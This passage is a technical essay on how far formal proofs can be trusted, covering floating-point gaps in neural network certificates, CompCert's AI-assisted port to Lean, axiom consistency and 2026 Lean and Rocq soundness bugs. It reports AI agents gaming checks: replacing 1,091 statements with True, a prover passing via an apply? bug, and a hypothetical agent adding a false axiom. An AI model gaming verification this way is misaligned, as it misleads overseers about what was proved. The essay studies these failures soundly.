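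For robustness, the exceptions would have to be borderline cases. Let m be the smallest margin, anywhere in the permitted region, by which the correct label's score beats the others. If m > 0, a program that cuts the region into smaller and smaller pieces and computes bounds for each will eventually prove it. If m < 0, a search through inputs with rational coordinates will eventually find a violation. Both searches can run forever only if m is exactly 0. The statement "m > 0" is Σ1, with the list of pieces as its witness, and "m ≥ 0" is Π1. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on networks that control machines, similarly relaxes every constraint by a small fraction δ, which makes the problem decidable. An engineer who rejects any network with a margin below some δ does not need Schanuel's conjecture.

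### Proofs about one arithmetic, machines that use another

A floating-point number, or float, consists of a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the point. Common machine learning software uses 32-bit floats by default, which have 24 binary digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 is not one of them, and adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

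The answer is 1 with real numbers, with 64-bit floats, and with 32-bit floats if the machine does the subtraction first. ZFC, Lean and Rocq can all prove these facts once someone has defined floats, which the compiler in the next section also required. The facts don't conflict, because they are about different operations written with the same symbols, + and −. A certificate over the real numbers can therefore be a valid theorem even though the deployed network breaks the rule.

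In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such failures in networks trained for robustness by ordinary methods. They used 32 images of handwritten digits, 32 small colour photographs and MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify would only just certify it, so that some permitted variation came very close to changing the label. Then they made tiny random changes to that variation, looking for one where rounding errors changed the label. They tested each image with five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a mislabelled image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. MIPVerify's solver also used floats, so some of the error may have come from the verifier.

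Jia and Rinard reject the idea of fixing this by verifying ε = 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the safety margin. A network's designer can make the error as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, did this by adding a neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They wired the neuron into a digit classifier so that one of the two values switches the network to wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version did the reverse.

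They also built neurons whose output depends on the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if ω comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. An easier variant depended on how many images the computer processed at once. On the same graphics processor and software, accuracy went from 0.11% with one image at a time to 98.11% with ten.

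Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier set-ups on the sabotaged networks. None was reliable on the network that reacts to precision or on the one with 512 ones, although all ten caught the easiest of the order-based designs. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the sabotage in the network with 512 ones, but a different order of addition would. Since they designed the networks to fail, the results don't show how often ordinary networks fail, but they matter to anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not reveal the sabotage, because these networks are safe in exact arithmetic.

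One approach that helps is to fix the hardware, precision and order of operations, then compute bounds that follow the same order and rounding. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the claim about it is decidable in principle. But the common file format for exchanging networks doesn't record enough of these details, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so the few studies that verify at this level work from program code, usually in C. Another approach is to restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough that rounding to the nearest step removes the errors.

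### Competitions, certificates and Lean

The mismatch between real and floating-point arithmetic also makes it hard to say which verifier is right. In the annual verification competition, each tool must either prove a property or produce a counterexample. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the specification exactly on a fixed version of reference software. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict still depends on the implementation for inputs very close to the boundary.

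The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with one answer marked wrong. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, none marked wrong. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. NeuralSAT came fourth and had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample.

A good score is weaker evidence than a proof, however, because the judges usually discover a wrong "safe" result only if another tool produces a violation. SobolBox, for example, returned "safe" 204 times using sampling and optimisation, a method labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in its own description, and the judges marked only two of all its results wrong. Some test problems now have answers known in advance or hidden counterexamples, which makes such errors easier to catch.

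In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof with every "safe" answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that verifiers are too large and too heavily optimised to prove correct, but a small program that checks their certificates can be. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, present a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first formally verified checker for such proofs. This removes most of the verifier from the trusted base, but the gap between real numbers and floats remains if the certificate is about real numbers.

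*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of arithmetic part of the theorem. Users define a network once in Lean, then choose whether to interpret it over real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floats. Lean's kernel cannot be used to reason about Lean's built-in floats, so George and colleagues defined 32-bit floating-point arithmetic at the level of individual bits. They proved that, barring overflow and invalid values, its basic operations give the rounded real-number result.

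So far this works only on a small scale. On 30 digit-recognition problems in the competition's format, the methods that run inside Lean proved 6 safe, while an outside program found bounds good enough for 13. Even for those 6, Lean recomputed the bounds with its fast built-in floats, so the trusted base still includes that arithmetic. With the bit-level floats, one stage of designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. Users who need speed can run the network on a graphics processor instead, but they must then assume that the processor's arithmetic agrees with the definition in Lean.

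## A verified compiler moved from Rocq to Lean

Even after an engineer has proved the pump's C program safe, a faulty compiler can turn it into unsafe machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof against such faults. According to its annotated source code (CompCert, 2025), its developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq's own language and proved it correct there. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, report moving the verified core to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI coding agents at once.

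The move from Rocq to Lean is the closest thing so far to an experiment that changes the foundation and keeps the guarantee fixed. The libraries, the kernel and the tools for running the compiler changed too, so the move doesn't isolate the effect of the foundation. Still, the errors that came up during the move were in definitions and statements, and none came from the strength of the axioms.

### The theorem that had to survive

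For every C program p, assembly program a and description ξ of the outside world, the theorem is:

compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ BackwardSim(C(p, ξ), A(a, ξ))

C(p, ξ) and A(a, ξ) are mathematical definitions of how the two programs run when calls to the outside, such as reading a sensor, behave as ξ describes. BackwardSim means that whatever an observer can see the assembly program do, the C program could have done too. This holds until the C program performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. After that, the theorem does not restrict what the assembly program does.

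The pump's observable events are button readings and doses. If the C program never delivers two doses too close together and has no undefined behaviour, the assembly program won't deliver two doses too close together either.

The theorem is not in Π1, Σ1 or Π2 form, because it also covers programs that run forever, whose runs are infinite sequences of events. But a hospital needs it only for particular programs. "The pump's assembly program never delivers two doses too close together" is a Π1 claim, so a proof of it can be trusted as long as the theory used is consistent, whether that is Lean's theory or Rocq's with the axioms that CompCert adds.

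### Two lists of axioms

The original proof assumes four axioms on top of Rocq's built-in rules. All four hold in Lean as well.

| Axiom in the original | Meaning | Where Lean gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof irrelevance | Any two proofs of the same proposition are equal | Built into the kernel's rules |
| Functional extensionality | Functions that agree on every input are equal | Follows from Quot.sound |
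| Excluded middle | Every proposition is true or false | Follows from Classical.choice and extensionality |
| Indefinite description | A proof that something with a property exists yields such a thing | Follows from Classical.choice |

Lean's own three axioms are propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. The axiom propext (propositional extensionality) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Classical.choice picks an element from any type that has one. Quot.sound makes related elements equal in a quotient type, which is a type built to treat them as the same.

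Excluded middle follows from choice by an argument also found in Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Diaconescu*. Any proposition P defines two properties of a Boolean b: "b is true, or P holds" and "b is false, or P holds". Each property holds for some Boolean, so choice picks one for each. If P holds, every Boolean has both properties, so extensionality makes the properties equal and choice picks the same Boolean both times. So if the two picks differ, P is false. If they agree, the same Boolean has both properties, and since it can't be both true and false, P is true. Two Booleans are always either equal or different, so P is either true or false.

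The original list is also partly redundant. Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.ClassicalFacts* derives proof irrelevance from excluded middle, so CompCert did not need to assume proof irrelevance separately. Propext is the only principle in Lean's list with no counterpart in the original.

Wang and colleagues traced all the dependencies of 75,348 declarations in the Lean version and found no axioms besides Lean's three. The agents discharged all 4,908 recorded proof obligations. The Lean code has 391,963 lines (including comments and blank lines), compared with 149,038 in the original. Producing the Lean version took at least 83 billion tokens of model input and output.

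The trusted base also changed in other ways. Lean's kernel replaced Rocq's. The original compiler relies on a tool called extraction to turn its Rocq definitions into an OCaml program. The port relies instead on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and Lean's runtime, plus an unverified bridge to the parts of CompCert that it reuses. These include the parser and the code that prints the assembly text, which the theorem does not cover in either version.

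### What the move disturbed

A pump that runs for years produces an endless sequence of events. CompCert represents such a sequence as coinductive data, an infinite object defined by a rule that always supplies the next piece. Lean 4.33 allows coinductive definitions for propositions but not for data, so the agents represented an endless trace as a function from positions to events, where trace(0) is the first event and trace(1) is the second.

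This changed what it means for two traces to be equal. In Lean, functions that agree at every position are equal, but in Rocq two coinductive streams can have the same event at every position without being provably equal. A theorem concluding that two traces are equal is therefore stronger in Rocq than in Lean. The agents kept CompCert's separate relation for "same events throughout", proved that in Lean it coincides with agreement at every position, and reviewed the places where the original used plain equality. The change doesn't affect the pump's safety claim, because a violation would show up in a finite part of the trace.

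Floating-point numbers caused more trouble. Lean's mathematical model of floats merges all "not a number" values into one, whereas CompCert keeps their signs and other bits, which a C program can inspect. The agents had to wrap Lean's model in a layer that tracks the exact bits. They also wrote a faulty conversion between 32-bit and 64-bit floats, so 1.0 came out as 0 when it was widened to 64 bits and then converted to an integer.

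One theorem about floats became false in the move to Lean because it lost two assumptions. It states that a number in standard form passes a size test if it is below 2^emax, where emax is the format's largest exponent. The Rocq original assumes that the precision is positive and smaller than emax. Lean drops background assumptions that a statement does not mention, so the Lean version had neither. The agents found a counterexample with precision 2 and emax 1. The number 1 is below 2^emax = 2, but the test requires its exponent, 0, to be at most 1 − 2 = −1. The agents restored the assumptions and proved the theorem.

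The agents discovered this mistake because nobody can prove a false statement in a consistent theory. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. The first audit of the translation found 1,091 statements that agents had replaced with True, which is trivially provable. If the audit had missed them, the kernel would have accepted a one-word proof of each. The project had been building without errors, partly because the main build file did not import any of the translated modules.

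Some of these would have been found later anyway, since a lemma that only states True is no use in the proofs that depend on it. But no later proof depends on the final theorem, so an error there, or in the definitions of C and assembly that it uses, could go unnoticed. Those are the parts that people most need to read. Mistakes in the definitions of the compiler's intermediate languages cannot weaken the guarantee, because the final theorem doesn't mention those languages.

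Wang and colleagues ran eleven broad rounds of review, mostly by agents. The number of units with critical findings peaked at 104 out of about 166 and fell to one, which a targeted recheck then closed. However, 25 units still had no accepted result in the last review of the obligations list, and the expert waived the final planned checks.

### No proof links the two versions

The Lean theorem is about the Lean definitions of C and assembly. Nobody has proved in any proof assistant that these match CompCert's definitions in Rocq. Such a proof would require formalizing one system's logic inside the other, or both inside a third. The evidence that they match is the reviews and a large set of tests.

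The strongest test compared the two compilers' internal versions of each program after each of nine stages. With optimisation switched on, the versions were identical byte for byte at every stage for all 18,807 programs compared. To confirm that this test could detect errors, Wang and colleagues broke the Lean stages one at a time, and each fault showed up on at least one program. They also ran 202 functions from the specification on 37.4 million inputs, again with identical results. For basic floating-point operations such as addition, this is the only evidence that the two specifications agree. Compiled programs behaved differently in 37 test records. Two involved programs with undefined behaviour, and the other 35 involved programs that passed structures to code from a different compiler with a different calling convention.

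These tests are good evidence that the two compilers do the same thing, but weaker evidence that the two theorems mean the same thing, since no test runs the Lean definition of C as a whole. If a mistranslated rule made ordinary subtraction undefined, the compiler would still produce the same output and the theorem would still be true, but the theorem would no longer cover any program that subtracts, including the pump's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an error of this kind would not change any test result.

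People who trust the Rocq version because experts have studied its definitions for years cannot simply extend that trust to the Lean version. Someone has to read the Lean definitions of the source and target languages and the final theorem. This is much less work than reading 391,963 lines, and users of the Rocq version faced the same task.

The choice of proof assistant may also matter for reasons other than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of active work on each version to make compiled programs faster while keeping the theorem. Compared with the original CompCert, the Lean version reduced running time on 29 test programs by 11.7% and the Rocq version by 2.3%. The Lean version took about twice as long to compile them, however. Each version had only one attempt, so the difference could come from the libraries, the code's layout or luck.

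### How strong the foundations are

CompCert moved between two closely related type theories. Other moves cover more distance, and consistency strength is the natural way to measure it.

| Proof assistant | Foundation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light | Higher-order logic with an axiom of infinity | Below ZFC |
| Metamath (main library) | Set theory | ZFC |
| Rocq with excluded middle and choice | Dependent type theory | ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for each n |
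| Lean with its three axioms | Dependent type theory | ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for each n |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | Above all of these |

Higher-order logic starts from an infinite collection of individuals and can form the set of all subsets only finitely many times in a row. ZFC can collect everything this produces into a single set. That set is a model of higher-order logic, so ZFC proves the logic consistent. Some theorems of ZFC can't be proved in weaker systems. nLab's *effects of foundations on core mathematics* gives an example about certain topological spaces, which ZF proves but Zermelo's older set theory does not, because the theorem needs an unending series of ever larger infinite sizes. The invariants of pumps and compilers don't require infinite sets anywhere near that large.

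The entries for Rocq and Lean rest on two translations. Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) interprets an idealised version of Rocq's type theory in set theory. Each type becomes a set, each function type becomes the set of all functions between two sets, and each proposition becomes 0 or 1. Universes, which are types whose elements are themselves types, are the difficult part. A universe has to contain the function type between any two of its members, and a set with the matching property has the size of an inaccessible cardinal. Interpreting a theory with n universes requires n − 1 inaccessible cardinals.

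In the other direction, Werner built sets inside the type theory. A set consists of a type A and a function that assigns a set to each element of A. For the pair {x, y}, A is the Booleans, and the function assigns x to true and y to false. With excluded middle and some forms of choice, n + 2 universes are enough for ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. The hierarchies of universes and inaccessible cardinals therefore interleave. Werner left open how much of the strength depends on the choice axioms, and *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets* repeats his observation that set theory's replacement axiom seems to need a form of choice. Since CompCert assumes excluded middle and indefinite description, its original axioms appear to have about the same consistency strength as Lean's, at least if Rocq's later additions make no difference.

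Mario Carneiro proved the corresponding result for Lean in 2019. He wrote on Lean Zulip (2021), the Lean community's chat forum, that Lean is equiconsistent with ZFC plus "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each n, meaning that if either theory is consistent, so is the other. His result concerns Lean's rules on paper, whereas *Lean4Lean* is a project to verify a Lean proof checker inside Lean. Carneiro wrote on Lean Zulip (2024) that without its three axioms, Lean is "much different from ZFC, but probably not different in consistency strength", though he had not yet proved the claim about strength.

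Mizar's set theory is stronger than Lean's. It places every set inside a universe closed under the usual ways of forming sets, which gives an inaccessible cardinal above every cardinal. It therefore proves Lean's theory consistent.

Equiconsistent theories can prove different things about programs. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is equiconsistent with PA but proves that some program halts when it actually runs forever. Rute (2025) asked in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* whether Lean and its matching set theory, ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals, might differ in this way. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) ruled this out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by showing that the two prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic.

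To get from set theory to Lean, Bresolin and Mamino start with Werner's sets inside Lean and prove that the finite numbers among them match Lean's own type of natural numbers. They need this step because Lean can also build models of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, and the numbers in those models do not match Lean's. They checked this half of the proof in Lean. The other half uses Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory, in which they show that Lean's numbers become a copy of the usual ones.

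Every Π1, Σ1 and Π2 claim is a sentence of second-order arithmetic, so moving between Lean and this set theory cannot change which safety or termination claims are provable. The theorem does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, but safety claims about programs rarely involve those.

Moving between Lean and plain ZFC can matter in principle, because Lean proves that ZFC is consistent. The more practical problem is that a Lean proof formally relies on all of Lean's theory, even for a claim that PA could prove. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, wrote on Lean Zulip (2025) that Carneiro had considered processing finished proofs to show that they did not need inaccessible cardinals. This is apparently hard, because universes appear everywhere in the theory. A user who wants the weaker assumption would probably have to prove the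 claim again in a weaker system.

### Axioms that contradict each other

A bad choice of axioms can make a proof of a Π1 claim untrustworthy only by making the theory inconsistent. This can happen even if each axiom is harmless on its own.

Univalence is an axiom of homotopy type theory. Roughly, it makes two types equal whenever there is a reversible translation between them, and different translations give different proofs of equality. The Booleans have two reversible translations to themselves, one that changes nothing and one that swaps true and false, so univalence gives two proofs of Bool = Bool. Converting true along the proof that came from swapping gives false. Uniqueness of identity proofs is the principle that any two proofs of the same equation are equal. Together with univalence, it makes the swap equal to the translation that changes nothing, and so true = false.

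The *Propositions* chapter of Lean's language manual lists a built-in rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable. Equations are propositions in Lean, so any two proofs of the same equation are interchangeable too. This property, called uniqueness of identity proofs, makes univalence inconsistent in Lean, as Jean Abou Samra pointed out on Lean Zulip (2025).

Rocq without added axioms leaves the matter open. Homotopy Type Theory's *Univalence versus Extraction* (2012) explains that univalence need not make Rocq inconsistent, but that it conflicts with extraction. Extraction discards proofs, assuming that no result depends on them, but the result of a conversion along Bool = Bool depends on which proof it uses. A consistent axiom could therefore lead to an extracted program that does not match its theorem. CompCert relies on extraction, but it also assumes proof irrelevance,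 which already rules out univalence for Rocq's ordinary equality.

Another conflict involved propositional extensionality and the guard checker, a part of Rocq's kernel. Rocq has to reject functions that never finish. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) gives the example boom(x) = boom(x), which is supposed to return a proof of False, the proposition that has no proofs. If the kernel accepted this definition, boom(0) would prove False. The guard checker prevents this by requiring each recursive call to use a smaller piece of the original input.

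In late 2013, Rocq users found a way around the checker. *Maxime Dene's bug fixed* (Altenkirch, 2014) gives a version for the related system Agda. It uses a type W whose elements all have the form wrap(f), where f is a function from the empty type to W. The version with propositional extensionality goes as follows.

1. There is a function from the empty type to W, because it never has to produce an output. So W has an element. Read as propositions, both W and "empty type → W" are true.
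2. Propositional extensionality makes the two propositions equal, so any f can be converted into an element of W.
3. The checker counted f as a smaller piece of wrap(f), which is right, and still counted it as smaller after the conversion, which is wrong.
4. The checker therefore accepted a function g from W to False with g(wrap(f)) = g(f converted to W). Applying g to an element of W gives a proof of False.

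Dénès (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, traced the problem to the checker's definition of "smaller piece". Without the axiom of propositional extensionality there was no contradiction, but the axiom could be proved false in Rocq. According to Altenkirch, the same problem made Rocq incompatible with univalence. Another paradox, involving infinite data, soon followed, and Abel (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, reproduced it in Agda. Dénès made the checker stricter in 2014, and others have changed it since. Tan and Forster describe about 1,000 lines of code with no exact specification, so proofs about what the checker allows are not yet possible.

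Lean's kernel has no guard checker because it permits only a fixed form of recursion for each type, and Lean translates other recursive definitions into that form. The Lean version of CompCert relies on three axioms, including propositional extensionality, which could be refuted in Rocq until 2014. This axiom is true in Carneiro's set-theoretic interpretation of Lean because each proposition is interpreted as either 0 or 1.

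The remaining conflict concerns Set, Rocq's universe of ordinary data types such as numbers. A universe is impredicative if a type in it may be defined by quantifying over all types, including itself. Rocq's propositions are impredicative, and an option makes Set impredicative too. In an impredicative universe, excluded middle implies that any two elements of the same type are equal. For propositions this is only proof irrelevance, but in Set it would make 0 equal to 1. Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens* confirms that classical logic is inconsistent with an impredicative Set.

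Excluded middle for propositions does not cause this by itself, but it does when combined with choice. For any data type A, "A has an element" is a proposition, so it is true or false. If it is true, choice produces an element of A, which gives excluded middle for data types. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious errors, records that axioms in the standard library of real numbers were once inconsistent with an impredicative Set. CompCert's proof assumes both excluded middle and indefinite description, so it would guarantee nothing under this option.

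The best protection against contradiction is a single model in which every axiom and rule in use holds. Werner's interpretation provides one for excluded middle and choice, and Carneiro's provides one for Lean's three axioms. Someone who adds an axiom that no such model covers is relying on nobody having found a contradiction yet.

### Translating proofs automatically

One can translate the proofs step by step instead of proving everything again. This works best between systems with similar logics, such as the various versions of higher-order logic, or from a simple logic to a richer one. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes an automatic translation from HOL Light to Rocq. HOL Light records even trivial steps, such as renaming a variable, so the translation of its Multivariate library takes up 91 gigabytes. Rocq checked it in 21 hours, while HOL Light needs two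 and a half hours to check and record the same proofs.

The translation uses a file that matches HOL Light's concepts to Rocq's, so that a theorem about natural numbers in HOL Light becomes one about Rocq's own natural numbers. Copying HOL Light's definitions literally would instead produce theorems about a second type of natural numbers, separate from the one Rocq users work with. For a safety claim, this matching determines what the translated theorem means. The translated proof also needs axioms in Rocq for the classical principles built into HOL Light.

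Some proofs cannot be translated into a weaker logic. Lean proves that ZFC is consistent, but higher-order logic is too weak to prove this unless it is inconsistent, so no translator can carry the proof over. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem shows that proofs of second-order arithmetic claims could be translated automatically from Lean to Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, given enough inaccessible cardinals. Someone would first have to formalise Carneiro's interpretation in Isabelle/ZF, and Bresolin and Mamino leave open whether the result would be practical.

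Language models instead translated CompCert. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best model tested, GPT-5.5, translated 36 of 696 proofs from real libraries on the first attempt. Their own agents, which were mostly newer and could retry, completed all 4,908 obligations, but they could make a different mistake in each theorem statement. A mechanical translator applies the same rules every time, so people can examine the rules once instead of comparing every statement with its original.

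Either method also puts the result through a second kernel, which gives some protection against errors in the first.

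## Proofs of falsehood accepted by Lean and Rocq in 2026

A second kernel is useful because kernels contain errors. A soundness bug lets someone get a kernel to accept both that the pump is safe and that it is unsafe. Claims of Π1 form are as vulnerable as any others, and choosing weaker axioms does not help.

In 2026, people working with language models found proofs of False that Rocq, Lean and two of Lean's alternative kernels accepted.

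### From March to September

In March, Tristan Stérin reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had helped him find seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. He also found two in nanoda, a separate Lean kernel written in Rust by Chris Bailey, and one in Lean4Lean. Stérin cautioned that the model had not received equal expert hints for each system, so the counts can't be used to rank the systems.

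In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's official kernel. A definition must not contain a free variable, meaning a placeholder that nothing introduces. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, which are definitions whose contents other proofs cannot look into. Exploiting the bug requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, according to the release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Lean files can contain such programs because people extend Lean by writing code in Lean itself. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, so the developers did not regard the bug as a new danger. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs whose writers may be trying to cheat.

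The next bug did affect comparator. The Collatz conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, leads to 1 from every starting number. This is a Π2 claim. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. The official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted the file. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

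Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an analysis of the bug by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The bug involves nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. A discussion on Lean Zulip confirms that the kernel itself translates these types into simpler ones, in this case by building an auxiliary type for "list of trees". Some types also have phantom parameters, which their contents never mention. The kernel lost these parameters in the translation, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them, and an ill-typed expression was enough to derive False. Ordinary source code cannot trigger the bug because other software checks the parameters before the kernel receives the type. Someone has to send the type to the kernel directly.

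The old copy of nanoda did check the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on the name of a type. In the place that the official kernel ignored, the "disproof" put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, so one file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models had become strong enough to make them.

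Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August, and its release notes list three further soundness bugs. One was in the module system. Another let a user's names clash with names the kernel invents for nested types. The third involved universe levels, the numbers Lean attaches to its universes of types, with propositions at the lowest level. A level can be an expression containing variables, and the kernel failed to recognise that some expressions could evaluate to the level of propositions. Only the third bug could get past comparator.

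Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The fixes shipped in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August and were summarised in the 4.34.0 release notes on 14 September.

The first concerned equality. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation alone, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its procedure never declares unequal expressions equal, but it can confirm a = b and b = c and still fail to recognise a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped together expressions it had found equal, so whether it recognised a = c depended on which comparisons it had already made. Every equality it accepted was still correct. But other parts of the kernel assumed that the same comparison always gives the same result, and a crafted file exploited the inconsistency to make the kernel generate a faulty induction rule.

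The second bug was in the test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not allow data to be read out of a proof. Otherwise, reading 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition would give 0 = 1. For certain ill-formed inputs, the test returned "not a proposition" when it should have rejected them, and the kernel then allowed data to be read out.

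The third was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. Each object has a 32-bit count of the references to it, and Lean reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. After about 4.3 billion references, the count wrapped around. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data and produce a proof of False. According to the notes for version 4.33.1, older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, contain bugs that can also make Lean produce wrong results. The official Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

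| Bug in Lean | Part at fault | Fixed in | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | Kernel | 4.32.1 | Comparator unaffected |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Kernel | 4.32.2 | Current nanoda unaffected, Lean4Lean affected |
| Clashing names in nested types | Kernel | 4.33.0 | Comparator unaffected |
| Unrecognised level of propositions | Kernel | 4.33.0 | Comparator affected |
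| Module system bug | Module system | 4.33.0 | Comparator unaffected |
| Equality answers that depend on order | Kernel | 4.33.1 | Nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | Kernel | 4.33.1 | Nanoda affected, Lean4Lean believed unaffected |
| Overflowing reference counter | Runtime | 4.33.1 | Nanoda unaffected |

These bugs are in the software that implements Lean's theory, not in the theory itself, so correcting the software is enough. If the theory were inconsistent, every kernel that implemented it correctly would accept a proof of False, and only a change of rules or axioms would help. Engineers who proved the pump safe in June can recheck the same proof with a patched kernel and keep it if it passes.

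Selsam's three bugs also require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. Proofs written by AI models probably count as untrusted even when nobody intends to cheat, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof gets the same reward for exploiting a kernel bug as for a valid proof.

### Compiled code and missing theorems

Some failures bypass the kernel. Suppose an engineer wants to prove the thermostat safe by checking all 8,192 of its states. Lean's decide tactic, a command that constructs a proof, has the kernel run the check by its own rules, which can be slow. The native_decide tactic compiles the check to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom that the answer is correct. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler, the runtime, and any fast replacement code programmers have supplied for particular functions.

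In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that uses this route. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean's function for extracting part of a string had a logical definition that did not match its compiled code. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, these results made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, given the axiom that native_decide had added. The mismatch resembles the one between real and floating-point arithmetic in neural network certificates.

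Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch while trying out a code-review method. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The Lean version of CompCert uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so none of its proofs depend on native_decide.

An older Lean bug could make a proof appear to succeed without reaching the kernel. The apply? tactic searches the library for a theorem that finishes the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. Before version 4.20.0, an error involving universe levels could stop Lean after apply? inserted the placeholder but before the theorem reached the kernel. Lean then reported no errors, although it had never checked or even stored the theorem.

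Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, identified at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, that passed the evaluation because of this bug. One was for a competition problem about an n × n matrix of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows. The model had to show that any a × b block of 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. At the decisive step it wrote `apply?`, and the evaluation counted the problem as solved. No improvement to the kernel would have prevented this. The evaluation needed to check that a finished theorem with the right name and statement existed at the end.

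### Axioms added by hand

A correct kernel also certifies nonsense if someone gives it a false axiom. Suppose an AI agent is proving something about the pump's countdown and gets stuck on a step that looks obvious, so it adds the step as an axiom:

(a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at 0. So 2 − 3 is 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, but the axiom implies that (2 − 3) + 3 is 2. The agent can use the resulting 3 = 2 to prove the pump safe, whatever its program does, and every inference in the proof will be valid.

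Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on five benchmarks for Lean provers. The checks flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders in the 325 problems of ProverBench. If a problem file states its own goal as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list would expose the agent's subtraction axiom, and it exposes the Fermat "proof", because native_decide adds an entry to the three standard axioms. An extra axiom can be legitimate, as when a project assumes a hard published result. But Jason Rute warned on Lean Zulip in December 2025 that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

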